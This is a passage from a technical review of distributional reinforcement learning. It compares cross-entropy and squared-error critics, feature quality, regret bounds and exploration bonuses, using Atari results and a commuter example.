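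Another test of moving targets compared Q-learning with SARSA on recorded Atari games. Q-learning builds its target from whichever next action the critic currently rates highest, so the policy it evaluates changes as the critic learns. SARSA uses the next action in the recording, so that policy stays fixed. HL-Gauss had a clear advantage with Q-learning, but most of that advantage disappeared with SARSA.

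Farebrother and colleagues take this as evidence that cross-entropy helps with a changing policy. It is fairly good evidence, but SARSA also removes another difficulty. Unlike SARSA, Q-learning can train on the critic's predictions for next actions that hardly appear in the recordings, and those predictions may be far too high. HL-Gauss could help partly by limiting the damage from training on them. A cap on the predicted values can't fully explain the gain, because giving the squared-error critic a softmax over the same range didn't help.

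The sticky-action and SARSA results are also hard to explain with a single cause. In deterministic games, the policy still changes during training, yet HL-Gauss had no clear advantage. With SARSA, the targets still vary because the recorded next actions vary, yet most of the advantage vanished. Cross-entropy may help most when targets are both noisy and moving. A scalar critic could average out noise with small steps or follow moving targets with large ones, but not both at once. Varying the noise and the policy separately in the same agent could test this.

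### Can a scalar critic get the same benefit?

Clipping errors is the most obvious of several remedies for uneven gradients that are simpler than predicting 51 probabilities, but it changes what the critic learns. The original DQN clipped each error to between −1 and 1. At the commuter's third station, where the average return is −8, a critic that does this settles at −5.25, because four errors of 0.25 on good days balance one clipped error of 1 on the day of the breakdown. The agent would therefore take the train even if walking the last stretch took only 6 minutes, less than the train's average of 8.

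Cross-entropy evens out the gradients without this bias. Imani and colleagues' result on the best prediction under HL-Gauss implies that a categorical critic trained on the same journeys would still predict an average of about −8, if its bins were narrow and covered both returns. On the CT images, they clipped the combined gradient of a whole batch. This distorts the average less because the errors partly cancel before clipping, but it closed only a third of the gap.

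Rescaling the targets doesn't seem to be enough either. Imani and colleagues scaled the squared-error targets to between 0 and 1, and HL-Gauss still had the lower absolute error. In reinforcement learning, the right scale also changes as the policy improves, so a fixed divisor has the same problem that Chang and colleagues found with a fixed grid. XQC instead divides rewards by a running estimate of the spread of returns.

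There is better evidence for normalisation inside the network. In XQC, replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation lowered the score more than replacing cross-entropy with squared error did. A researcher with a scalar critic might therefore gain more from changing the network than from changing the loss. But the squared-error version of XQC kept batch normalisation and weight rescaling and still did worse than the cross-entropy version. Voelcker and colleagues combined layer normalisation with HL-Gauss in REPPO, and removing only HL-Gauss hurt performance. In these two agents, normalisation added to the categorical critic's benefit rather than replacing it.

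*EasyPPO* (2026) takes a more targeted approach to language models. For a scalar critic, the expected squared gradient at the output is

E[(Q − y)²] = (Q − E[y])² + Var(y)

As the critic learns, the first term shrinks and the variance of the returns remains. Questions with unpredictable results then dominate the updates, even when the critic predicts their average correctly. *EasyPPO* divides out an estimate of this noise for each question, which largely evens out the gradients. Some outliers remain, so it also splits each batch into four smaller ones and clips the gradient of each separately, which limits how much one outlier can affect the total. The comparison didn't include a categorical critic, so it's unclear whether cross-entropy would have improved the results further.

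The gradient argument is weakest for language models with rewards of 0 or 1, where a critic that keeps its predictions in that range never has an error above 1. If such a critic uses two bins to predict the chance of success p, its cross-entropy gradient for each logit is p − y or its negative, where y is the target. This is the same size as the squared-error gradient. In *Start Classifying*, critics trained with these two losses led to almost the same average accuracy. HL-Gauss did about 3 points better than either, and a limit on large gradients can't explain that difference.

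## Whether richer predictions improve the network's internal features

A critic's earlier layers turn its input, such as a game screen, into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, or head, turns the features into predictions. On small tasks with fixed features, C51 learned more slowly than DQN, but it generally did better once the network could learn its own features. This fits the 2017 conjecture that extra predictions about the return improve the features. An auxiliary task is an extra prediction that trains the same earlier layers. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) explains that such tasks shape the features indirectly and can speed up learning of the main task. On this view, predicting C51's 51 probabilities serves as a set of auxiliary tasks.

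### Two states with the same average

For the commuter, boarding the train and setting out on foot have the same average return, −18, but only the train's return varies, because the train breaks down one day in five. A scalar critic can give these two states identical features and still predict both averages correctly, but a distributional critic must give them different features to predict both distributions correctly, because its head makes identical predictions from identical features.

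Giving the two states different features could help later, when the policy improves. Suppose the commuter learns to take a taxi after a breakdown, which cuts the delay from 15 minutes to 5. The average return for the train rises to −16, while walking stays at −18. If the features already differ, the critic may only need new weights in its head to represent this change. Otherwise, the earlier layers must first learn to separate the states.

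However, a scalar critic doesn't have to merge the two states. Different inputs usually have different features when training starts, and squared error only fails to penalise the network for merging them. Separating states can also slow learning, because what the critic learns in one state then transfers less to the other.

### How an error reaches the features

Suppose a scalar critic predicts Q = w·φ, where φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights in the head. For the loss ½(Q − y)², the gradient with respect to the features is

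(Q − y)w

The target y affects only the size and sign of this gradient, so every sample pushes the features along the same line. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) derives the same restriction for an idealised critic that learns from all states at once.

A categorical critic has a separate weight vector wᵢ for each return value, and its cross-entropy gradient is

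Σᵢ (pᵢ − mᵢ)wᵢ

Suppose a network assigns probability one third to each of three return values, whose weight vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If the target puts all its probability on the first value, training moves the features in the direction (1, 0). For the second value the direction is (0, 1), and for the third it is (−1, −1). Each sample still moves the features in only one direction, but that direction combines several weight vectors and depends on the outcome.

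Over many samples, a scalar critic can still learn features that vary in many directions. The weights w change during training, so later samples push the features along different lines. DQN also has separate weights for each action, and the same push on the features changes the earlier layers differently for different inputs.

Having many outputs doesn't by itself remove the restriction. If a critic has a softmax but trains the average on squared error, the gradient is (Q − y) Σᵢ pᵢ(zᵢ − Q)wᵢ, and the target again affects only the gradient's size and sign. This may help to explain why that combination did no better than ordinary DQN on Atari. But extra gradient directions don't guarantee a better agent, since two-hot targets allow as many directions as HL-Gauss targets do and still did worse than squared error.

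### Features for a series of policies

Lyle and Rowland's theory also explains how features can stop improving. In a game with rare rewards, a scalar critic can fit its early experience by shrinking w towards zero. The gradient (Q − y)w then shrinks too, so the features hardly change.

Lyle and Rowland then analysed a critic with a very large number of heads, each with its own random, fixed weights. When every head predicts the average return, the features come to reflect which states lead to which, even without any reward. This happens because errors that change little from one state to the next fade slowest. Without rewards, however, the features also shrink towards zero. Giving each head a different random artificial reward to predict prevents this. A distributional critic would not prevent it by itself, because if every return is zero, the distribution is the same in every state.

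In Atari experiments, predicting random rewards generally helped in games with rare rewards, especially Montezuma's Revenge. But the theory gives a reason to doubt that adding predictions always helps. Heads that predict returns under several discount factors shape the features as if they all used the average discount factor, unless their weights start in suitably separate directions. These results cover heads that predict average returns, so they apply to C51 and quantile critics only by analogy.

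In *The Value-Improvement Path*, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued that good features must work for every policy an agent passes through. They proved that if the features can fit the value functions of all these policies to within ε, the long-run shortfall from the best policy is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this is 19,800ε, which is too loose a bound to predict performance.

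They tested the idea by adding auxiliary heads to Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimation, and training it on 57 Atari games. The best auxiliary tasks involved the values of past policies. In one of them, called PastMixture, every head predicted the same average return but learned at a different speed, so the slower heads retained traces of earlier values. Learning about past values roughly doubled the baseline's mean and median scores. The agent still chose its actions using its ordinary scalar head, and the extra heads did not have to learn the spread of returns, so richer predictions can help a scalar critic a great deal even when they don't include a return distribution.

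Dabney and colleagues also measured how closely each agent's features could fit its own value functions from later in training. The correlation between the fitting error and later scores was −0.995 for the agent that predicted the values of past policies, −0.518 for plain Double DQN, and +0.370 for an agent that predicted random rewards. They point out that these correlations don't establish cause, because a better agent tends to have both better features and higher future scores.

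They suggest that distributional critics benefit in a similar way. If two policies both give every action a nonzero probability, they have the same best and worst possible returns. The bound on how much the τ-quantile can differ between such policies is proportional to the smaller of τ and 1 − τ, so it is ten times tighter at the 5% quantile than at the median. Features that predict the tails should therefore remain useful as the policy changes. But the bound can be very loose. If one policy crashes a car on one trip in ten and another on one trip in a million, their 5% quantiles will be far apart, although both have the same worst case.

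They also found that in tasks without randomness, a distribution that updates in small steps becomes a mixture of its past targets, so its quantiles preserve earlier values much as PastMixture does. But C51 did worse than squared error when Farebrother and colleagues made the Atari games deterministic, which is evidence against this effect explaining C51's success on Atari. Adding PastMixture to Rainbow, which already has a distributional critic, raised the mean score but left the median unchanged. This is consistent with some overlap between the two methods, though Rainbow has too many other parts for the result to be clear.

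### Testing the features directly

To compare the features that different losses produce, Farebrother and colleagues trained critics on Atari for 200 million frames. They then froze everything except the head and trained a new linear head on the frozen features to see how well an agent could relearn the game. Features trained with cross-entropy gave better results than those trained with squared error, and HL-Gauss features did best. Since HL-Gauss trains on a single blurred number, a critic can evidently learn better features without learning the return distribution.

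The test doesn't show that the features caused the original agents' higher scores. Each critic learned from games its own agent played, and a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never sees. The stronger agent's features may be better because it played better. Training all the critics on the same recorded games before testing their features would remove this difference in training data.

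Imani and White looked for a similar benefit in ordinary regression and, according to Farebrother and colleagues, found that HL-Gauss did not improve the features, even though it halved the error on CT images. So HL-Gauss can help without improving the features. If it improves them in reinforcement learning, the likely reason is something that ordinary regression lacks, such as targets that keep changing.

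### Distributional predictions as a side task

A cleaner way to separate the features from the loss would be to add a C51 head to DQN's network but still choose actions with the scalar head. The C51 head would train the shared layers, while the scalar head would still learn from squared error. Replacing the C51 head with an HL-Gauss head would show whether any gain came from the distribution or from cross-entropy. No one appears to have published this experiment, but some similar ones exist.

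The closest study is *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a side task of judging whether two state-action pairs lead to similar returns. They proved that, with unlimited data, an idealised version gives two pairs the same features only if their return distributions match, up to the width of the bins used to compare returns. Adding this task to SAC, which uses a scalar critic, improved performance on simulated robots controlled from camera images.

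Liu and colleagues also tested it on 26 Atari games with only 100,000 steps, about two hours of human play. The median score rose from 16.7% to 18.5% of human level, and the agent scored higher in 21 of the 26 games, often by a small margin. The baseline was a version of Rainbow, so this result is less relevant to scalar critics. On Atari, they also treated moments between the same two rewards as having similar returns. Those moments are close together in time, so the network may have benefited from learning which situations occur near each other rather than from learning about returns.

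Side tasks unrelated to the task's return can also help, but not reliably. Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) found that training on random predictions about future observations was competitive with carefully designed auxiliary tasks, both on Atari and in DeepMind Lab's 3D environments. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (2023) reports that predicting the returns from random rewards improved only marginally on a DQN with a tuned learning rate. In REPPO, which already has an HL-Gauss critic, Voelcker and colleagues added the task of predicting the network's own next features. This was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. They suspect that it helps when the reward carries too little information to train the features.

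### Feature rank and dormant neurons

Researchers also measure features without training a new agent. Feature rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. To calculate it, *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) puts the features of many states in a matrix with singular values σᵢ and finds the smallest k for which

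(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ 0.99

If the squared singular values are 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5, the first two account for only 98% of the total, so the rank is 3. A related measure is the share of dormant neurons, which are units whose output is almost always close to zero.

Critics that bootstrap with squared error often end up with low-rank features that can't fit later targets. One possible reason is that the gradient with respect to the features is (Q − y)w, so if w changes slowly, repeated updates could stretch the features along a single line until most of their variation lies along it.

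Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, showed why this makes later learning harder. When the targets are fixed, the error of a linear head in a direction where the features have variance v shrinks in proportion to e^(−2vt), where t is training time. Halving the error takes 100 times as long in a direction with variance 0.01 as in one with variance 1. If the targets drift in the meantime, the head may never fit them.

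They then added a penalty that pushes the features towards equal variance in every direction. In a Q-learning agent on ten Atari games, this raised feature rank, reduced dormancy and improved final scores. This is fairly good evidence that better features can cause better performance. It doesn't show that cross-entropy helps by improving features, because they didn't change the loss for predicting returns. In a separate test, Saheb Pasand and colleagues trained image classifiers while repeatedly shuffling the labels, and the standard networks lost feature rank. Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, so that loss probably doesn't protect features from every kind of moving target.

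High rank isn't enough for high returns either. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) compared SAC critics with and without layer normalisation in 32 pairs of runs on Walker2d. Normalisation kept the rank high and left almost no dormant neurons. It also prevented the rapid growth in predicted values that triggered a warning in 17 of the ordinary runs. Yet in the 15 pairs without a warning, the runs with normalisation ended with about a third of the return of the ordinary runs.

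Few experiments measure feature rank under different critics in the same agent. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) comes close, with an Atari agent that combines IQN, a larger image network called Impala and several other improvements. The paper reports that removing any component other than Impala made little difference to feature rank, dormancy or the size of the weights. Removing IQN therefore seems to have barely changed these measures, but it lowered the score on the game Phoenix from 330,000 to 187,000. Removing Impala reduced the share of dormant neurons but lowered the Phoenix score to 21,000.

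The same experiment counts against the chattering hypothesis. On Phoenix, a single update changed the preferred action in 3.8% of states with IQN and in 0.5% without it. But IQN widened the gap between the values of the best two actions from 0.180 to 0.282, which may have made the agent's behaviour steadier from one moment to the next.

### Cause or consequence

The commute example gives a reason to doubt that most of the gain comes from separating states with equal averages. The first stretch always takes 5 minutes and the average return at the next station is −13, so an HL-Gauss critic's target for a commuter who has just boarded is always −18, the same as for walking. Training with HL-Gauss therefore encourages the network to separate the two states no more than training a scalar critic does, whereas training with C51 encourages it more. Yet HL-Gauss scored higher than C51 on Atari and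 had the best features in the frozen-feature test.

The better features probably result at least partly from easier optimisation. Cross-entropy gives the earlier layers more even gradients, and the features they learn then make the next set of targets easier to fit. If so, some of the benefit of cross-entropy would come through better features, which would explain why C51's advantage on small tasks appeared only when the network learned its own features. Predicting the distribution may itself improve the features too, but existing experiments don't isolate that effect.

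## When distributional learning needs less data

Easier optimisation and better features both concern how a neural network trains. Distributional learning could also help without a neural network, by estimating averages more accurately from the same amount of experience. When the data are noisy, other estimates of an average can be more accurate than the average of the data.

### The mean and the median

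Suppose n observations scatter around an unknown centre μ with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The density of an observation x is

p(x) = e^(−|x − μ|/b) / (2b)

where b sets the spread. The average and the median of this distribution are both μ, so the sample mean and the sample median can each estimate it. One observation has variance 2b², so the sample mean has variance 2b²/n. For large n, the variance of the sample median is about 1/(4np(μ)²). The density at the centre is 1/(2b), so this comes to b²/n. The median is therefore as accurate with 500 observations as the mean is with 1,000.

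A maximum-likelihood fit picks the distribution under which the observed data are most probable. For Laplace noise, log p(x) is −|x − μ|/b plus a constant, so the best fit sets μ to the sample median, which minimises the total absolute distance to the data. For Gaussian noise, the log density depends on the squared distance instead, so the best fit sets μ to the sample mean. The mean is also the better estimate in that case, because the median's variance is about 57% higher.

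The median estimates the average here only because Laplace noise is symmetric. At the commuter's third station, the median return is −5, the return on a good day, while the average is −8. More data would only bring the sample median closer to −5. Averaging many quantiles, as QR-DQN does, keeps some of the median's resistance to extreme observations and removes most of the bias.

### Giving noisy observations less weight

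Knowing the spread also helps when some observations are noisier than others. Suppose two train lines have the same average delay μ, but delays have a standard deviation of 1 minute on one line and 10 minutes on the other. A learner has records of 50 journeys on each. Minimising squared error gives all 100 journeys equal weight, and the variance of the estimate is (50 × 1 + 50 × 100)/100² = 0.505. A likelihood fit with bell curves instead minimises

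Σᵢ [(yᵢ − μ)²/(2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ]

which divides each squared error by the variance of that observation. If the fitted spreads are right, the variance of the estimate is 1/(50/1 + 50/100), or about 0.020. Equal weighting would need about 25 times as many journeys to match it.

This gain depends on the two lines sharing a prediction. If the learner stored a separate average for each line, giving one line less weight would not improve either estimate.

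*The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) describes a case where equal weighting leads to a bad decision. To illustrate with numbers, a learner has 10,000 records of the costs of actions A and B, and must decide which of two predictors is correct. In the common situation, A costs 1 once in 80,000 times and otherwise nothing, while B always costs 0.00125, so A is better. In a rare situation, which occurs about once in 10,000 records, A is equally likely to cost 0 or 1. Suppose the rare situation appears once and A happens to cost 0 in every record.

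| | Correct predictor | Wrong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A's average cost, common situation | 0.0000125 | 0.0025 |
| A's average cost, rare situation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total squared error | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Total cross-entropy | 0.8 | 25.0 |

Squared error is lower for the wrong predictor because of one noisy record, so the learner chooses B in the common situation. Wang, Kallus and Sun proved that this kind of mistake happens at least one time in ten. Cross-entropy is much lower for the correct predictor. A cost between 0 and 1 can't vary much if its average is close to 0, and cross-entropy accordingly penalises small errors near 0 more than equal errors near 0.5. Both predictors output a single number, so the learner avoids the mistake without predicting a distribution.

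### Quantile learning in a table

*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* tests whether quantiles can improve the estimate of an average when there is no neural network. Quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD) is the table version of QR-DQN's update. With m outputs per state, and a target r + γθⱼ(s′) from each output at the next state, it updates every output by

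θᵢ ← θᵢ + α(τᵢ − share of the targets below θᵢ)

where τᵢ is the probability level of output i.

Quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD) moves each output by at most the step size, α, per update, whereas ordinary temporal-difference learning (TD) moves its estimate by α times the error. If α is 0.1 and an outlier reward is 1,000 above the prediction, TD moves its estimate by 100, while QTD moves each output by at most 0.1. QTD can therefore use larger step sizes when the data are noisy, but it also moves slowly when the error is large and the target is reliable.

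QTD pays for its steadier updates with some bias, since a finite set of quantiles doesn't determine the average. Rowland, Tang and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between R_min and R_max,

bias ≤ (R_max − R_min) / (2m(1 − γ)²)

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 128 quantiles, the bias is at most 0.39, on returns that can range from 0 to 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit rises to 39 on a range of 100, which is too loose to be very useful. Doubling the number of quantiles halves the limit. TD has no such bias, but its updates can have unlimited variance.

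Rowland, Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on nine small environments, which combined three kinds of movement between states (a fixed cycle and two kinds of random transition) with three kinds of reward (fixed, bell-curve and exponential). Each method made 1,000 updates at its best step size, and the researchers repeated every run 1,000 times. QTD with 128 quantiles had the lower squared error in all six environments with random transitions, even when the rewards were fixed, and also in the cycle with exponential rewards.

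TD was far more accurate than QTD on the cycle with fixed rewards, because it can use a step size of 1 and copy each exact target. QTD's performance relative to TD improved steadily as more bell-curve noise was added to those rewards. QTD had a large advantage when rewards had infinite variance. It did about as well with 16 quantiles as with 128, but with only one, the median, it did worse than TD in several environments.

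They also ran a tabular version of the experiment that could separate the effect of the quantile loss from the effect of predicting the return distribution. Their variant of QTD averages the next state's outputs into a single number before computing the target. It was generally less accurate than QTD, and in several random environments less accurate than TD.

The likely reason is that a single target makes the updates noisier. If a state's median output is already correct, and half of QTD's targets lie above it and half below, QTD leaves it unchanged. The variant has only one target, which must lie above or below the output, so the output moves by half of α. Rowland, Tang and colleagues found that the variant's updates often had several times the variance of QTD's. This is the most direct evidence that learning the full return distribution can itself improve an estimate of the average.

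These experiments evaluate a fixed policy, and a better estimate doesn't always lead to better choices. In *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024) accept that QTD's smaller variance may make training more stable, but note that this doesn't imply lower losses for an agent that is still choosing its actions. Theorists are still working out how much data quantile methods need, in papers such as *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

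### Faster learning when the best cost is small

Theorists measure what an agent loses while it learns by its regret. Suppose each episode has a total cost between 0 and 1, such as travel time divided by the longest possible journey. If V* is the lowest achievable average cost and Vₖ is the average cost of the agent's policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = (V₁ − V*) + (V₂ − V*) + … + (V_K − V*)

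For standard methods that use squared error, the usual guarantee is that regret grows no faster than √K. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, proved a better guarantee for an agent that learns the distribution of costs by maximum likelihood. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, it is

Regret(K) ≤ H√(K V* dβ) + H²dβ

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and β grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate predictors. The eluder dimension d measures how hard the candidates are to tell apart. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations in which candidates can still disagree about each new situation after agreeing on all the earlier ones.

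This is a small-loss bound, because the first term shrinks with V*. If we ignore H, d and β, the bound after 10,000 episodes falls from 101 when V* is 1 to 11 when V* is 0.01 and 1 when V* is 0. The theory uses costs because the matching result for rewards is of little use. If the best achievable reward is 0, every policy is equally good, so there is nothing to learn.

The proof turns a good fit to the distribution into a good estimate of the average. Let f be the predicted distribution of a cost y and g the true one, with averages f̄ and ḡ. Define the mismatch between them as

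D = ∫ (f(y) − g(y))² / (f(y) + g(y)) dy

The gap between the averages is the integral of y(f − g). Wang, Zhou and colleagues split this into the product of y√(f + g) and (f − g)/√(f + g), and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since y lies between 0 and 1, y² is at most y, which gives

|f̄ − ḡ| ≤ √((f̄ + ḡ)D)

If D is 0.01, the estimate can be off by 0.1 when the averages add up to 1, but by only 0.02 when they add up to 0.04. A likelihood fit keeps D small on the data the agent has already seen, and the eluder dimension limits how often D can be large on new data.

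The agent also has to explore, so it keeps every candidate that fits the data nearly as well as the best one and acts on the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. The true distribution is very probably among those it keeps, so the predicted cost is at most V*. The regret in an episode is then at most the prediction error for the policy the agent used, and the inequality limits that error.

### Faster learning when returns vary little

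A policy can have a high cost that hardly varies, such as a walk that always takes 18 minutes. The small-loss bound gives little benefit there. Wang, Oertell and colleagues proved a second-order bound for the same algorithm, which replaces K V* with the sum of the variances of the returns:

Regret(K) ≤ H√((Var₁ + … + Var_K) dβ) + H^2.5 dβ

Here Varₖ is the variance of the total cost under the policy in episode k. Both distributions integrate to 1, so subtracting a constant from y doesn't change the integral of y(f − g). The new proof uses this to measure y from its average, which turns the factor f̄ + ḡ into a variance. For costs between 0 and 1, the variance is never larger than the average, so a second-order bound implies a small-loss bound, up to constants.

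Predicting a distribution helps most when outcomes barely vary, because the agent doesn't know in advance that they are predictable. Suppose an action always costs 0.50, and one candidate predicts that it always costs 0.51. A distributional learner can rule this candidate out after one observation, because the candidate gives the observed cost zero probability. A scalar learner has to allow for the difference being noise. If it discards a candidate only when the total squared error exceeds the best candidate's by 5, it needs 50,000 observations, since each adds 0.0001 to the gap.

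Both papers prove similar results for learning from a fixed set of records. The agent's shortfall relative to any given policy depends on how poorly the records cover that policy's actions, multiplied by the policy's cost or variance. Poor coverage therefore adds less to the shortfall when the policy's cost is low or predictable.

The proofs need two strong assumptions. The first, realisability, is that the candidates include the true distribution. The second, distributional completeness, is that applying the distributional Bellman equation to any candidate gives another candidate. C51 usually violates completeness because its targets don't lie on its grid until it projects them.

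### Tests on one-step decisions

Both groups tested their ideas on contextual bandits, which are one-step decision problems. The agent sees some information, chooses an action and observes that action's cost. The first task was to guess house prices, where a guess above the true price had a cost of 1 and any other guess had a cost of 1 minus the guess. The second was to rate the risk of life-insurance customers. The third was to classify images from CIFAR-100, where a wrong answer in the right broad category had half the cost of other wrong answers.

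Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared their distributional agent with SquareCB, which uses squared error, and FastCB, which uses two-outcome cross-entropy on a single number. Over ten seeds, the distributional agent had the lowest average cost on all three tasks. They note that existing theory can't fully explain why it beat FastCB, because FastCB has a small-loss bound of the same form. All the agents used neural networks, so easier optimisation could be part of the reason.

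Wang, Oertell and colleagues then compared DistUCB, the one-step version of their algorithm, with RegCB, which explores in the same way but uses squared error. The table gives the average cost over all episodes and over the last 100.

| Task | RegCB, all | DistUCB, all | RegCB, last 100 | DistUCB, last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.640 |
| Life insurance | 0.287 | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.236 |
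| CIFAR-100 | 0.890 | 0.862 | 0.854 | 0.823 |

DistUCB did better throughout, but with three seeds, every gap is smaller than the standard error of either average. Neither paper varied the noise or the best achievable cost while keeping the task the same, so the experiments don't test whether the gain grows when the bounds predict it should.

### Why the equivalence theorem still holds

The equivalence theorem covers categorical learners that use a table or fixed linear features and whose updates preserve the average. QTD also uses a table, but its updates need not preserve the average.

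The small-loss and second-order results fit distributions by likelihood instead of using the mixture update (or its Cramér equivalent). Using likelihood doesn't by itself reduce the data needed. If a table can store any probabilities for each state, the best likelihood fit is the observed frequencies, whose average is just the sample mean. *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about cross-entropy on a single number. In a table, cross-entropy has the same minimum as squared error, so it can help only when the candidates are restricted. The restriction can link predictions across states, as with the two train lines, or fix the shape of the distribution, as in the Laplace example.

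When the theorem's conditions hold, learning the distribution can't save data, but linear categorical learning needs little extra. In *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2025) proved an upper limit on the data needed that doesn't depend on the number of return values when that number is large.

### Getting the same bounds without distributions

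Several later results show that an agent can adapt to easy problems without learning a distribution. Wang, Kallus and Sun proved a small-loss bound for an agent that predicts one number and trains with binary cross-entropy. The bound requires only the ordinary form of completeness, for averages. *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar result for learning from a fixed dataset. Small-loss bounds are therefore a reason to replace squared error, but not to predict distributions.

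The case for distributions is stronger with second-order bounds. Wang, Kallus and Sun proved that fitting a single number with cross-entropy doesn't guarantee such a bound. In their example, action A costs 1 with probability slightly above one half and 0 otherwise, while B always costs 0.5. In at least a quarter of runs, chance makes A look no worse than B. This example doesn't show that distributions would help, because A's average determines its whole distribution, so a plain likelihood fit could make the same mistake. That mistake is consistent with a second-order bound, which includes the variance of the policy the learner chooses, because A's cost varies a great deal.

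Pacchiano (2024), in *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation*, proved a second-order bound using squared error, grouping observations by how uncertain the predictions are. The method only requires the candidates to include the true average. Pacchiano criticises distributional realisability as restrictive because in practice it tends to mean assuming simple noise, such as a bell curve. When the noise changes from round to round, the squared-error bound is worse than the distributional one by a factor of about √d, though Pacchiano suspects that a sharper analysis would remove this factor.

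Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same bound in *How Does Variance Shape the Regret in Contextual Bandits?* and proved that the distributional bound can't be improved in general. They also showed that low noise doesn't make every problem easy. Suppose one action always gives a reward of ½, and the others give 0, except that one of them gives 1 in a single unknown context. Even without noise, the agent has to search for that action and context.

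For ordinary regression, Li and Jun (2025), in *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss*, found a loss that adapts to the noise without modelling the variance or the distribution. A scalar learner can therefore get this benefit in principle, but the loss is currently hard to compute because training has to find the worst case over all rival predictors. The main advantage of a likelihood fit is that it adapts to the noise with a simple, familiar loss.

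### How much of this applies to deep networks

The bounds don't apply to C51 as people use it. They assume the agent finds the best fit exactly and searches all plausible candidates for the most optimistic one, which is computationally intractable in general. Wang, Zhou and colleagues note that their algorithm essentially becomes C51 if it explores with occasional random actions, replays old data and uses a fixed grid of returns. But the proof relies on the optimistic search, so the guarantee doesn't extend to C51. Wang, Kallus and Sun avoid the search by giving the agent both recorded and new data, though they still assume completeness.

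The constants are also very large. The full 2023 bound multiplies H²dβ by 18,000 and a logarithm. With only ten steps per episode, that term exceeds the largest possible regret until the agent has played well over a million episodes. Wang and colleagues argue that the success of distributional agents suggests the assumptions are close enough to true in practice. That inference is weak, because the same success could come from easier optimisation.

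Results on Atari fit the theory poorly. QTD's advantage is largest with extreme rewards, but standard Atari agents clip rewards to between −1 and 1. The second-order bounds favour distributional learning when returns vary little, yet Farebrother and colleagues found that C51 did worse than training with squared error once they made the games deterministic. The agent's own random actions still caused some variation in returns, so this result doesn't contradict the theorems, but it does make them an unlikely explanation for C51's high scores.

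## Using the predicted spread to explore and to correct overestimation

So far, the agent has learned a distribution but acted only on its average. It can also use the rest of the distribution to decide which actions to try or to build more cautious targets. Whether this helps depends on what the predicted spread measures.

### Two slot machines

An agent can be unsure of a return because the world is random, which researchers call intrinsic (or aleatoric) uncertainty, or because the agent has too little data, which they call parametric (or epistemic) uncertainty. Exploration should reduce parametric uncertainty. A common approach adds a bonus to the value of uncertain actions, so that the agent tries them and learns how good they are.

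Suppose slot machine A always pays 10, while B pays 0 or 18 with equal chance. B's average is 9 and its standard deviation is also 9. If the agent adds half the standard deviation to each machine's average as an exploration bonus, A scores 10 and B scores 13.5. More plays don't reduce the spread of B's payouts, so B will still score 13.5 after a million plays, and the agent will keep playing the worse machine forever.

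A bonus based on uncertainty about B's average would shrink as the agent plays B more. After n plays, the standard error of that average is 9/√n, which is 0.9 after 100 plays. A bonus of half the standard error would then add only 0.45, so B would score about 9.45 and the agent would switch to A.

A fully trained distributional critic predicts the spread of the returns, which is the wrong quantity for guiding exploration. Earlier in training, the predicted spread also contains errors that more data would remove. Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* that these errors are hard to separate from the spread of the returns.

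### A bonus that fades over time

Mavrin and colleagues first showed the problem with ten slot machines. The best had a standard deviation of 1 and the others 5, and an agent with a plain spread bonus kept favouring the noisy ones. They then multiplied the bonus by

cₜ = c√(log t / t)

where t is the number of steps so far. This is roughly how fast the estimation error of a quantile shrinks. On Atari they set c to 50, so the multiplier falls from about 1.5 after 10,000 steps to 0.06 after 10 million.

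They also counted only the spread above the median. With N quantiles θ₁ to θ_N, the agent takes the action with the highest Q + cₜσ₊, where

σ₊² = (1/2N) Σ (θ_N/2 − θᵢ)², summed over the upper half of the quantiles

An action therefore earns no bonus for occasional very low returns. Mavrin and colleagues report that, in a test with lopsided payouts, the upper-tail bonus beat one based on the full variance. This result is odd because they describe the best machine as the one with a long lower tail, which would give it the smallest upper-tail bonus.

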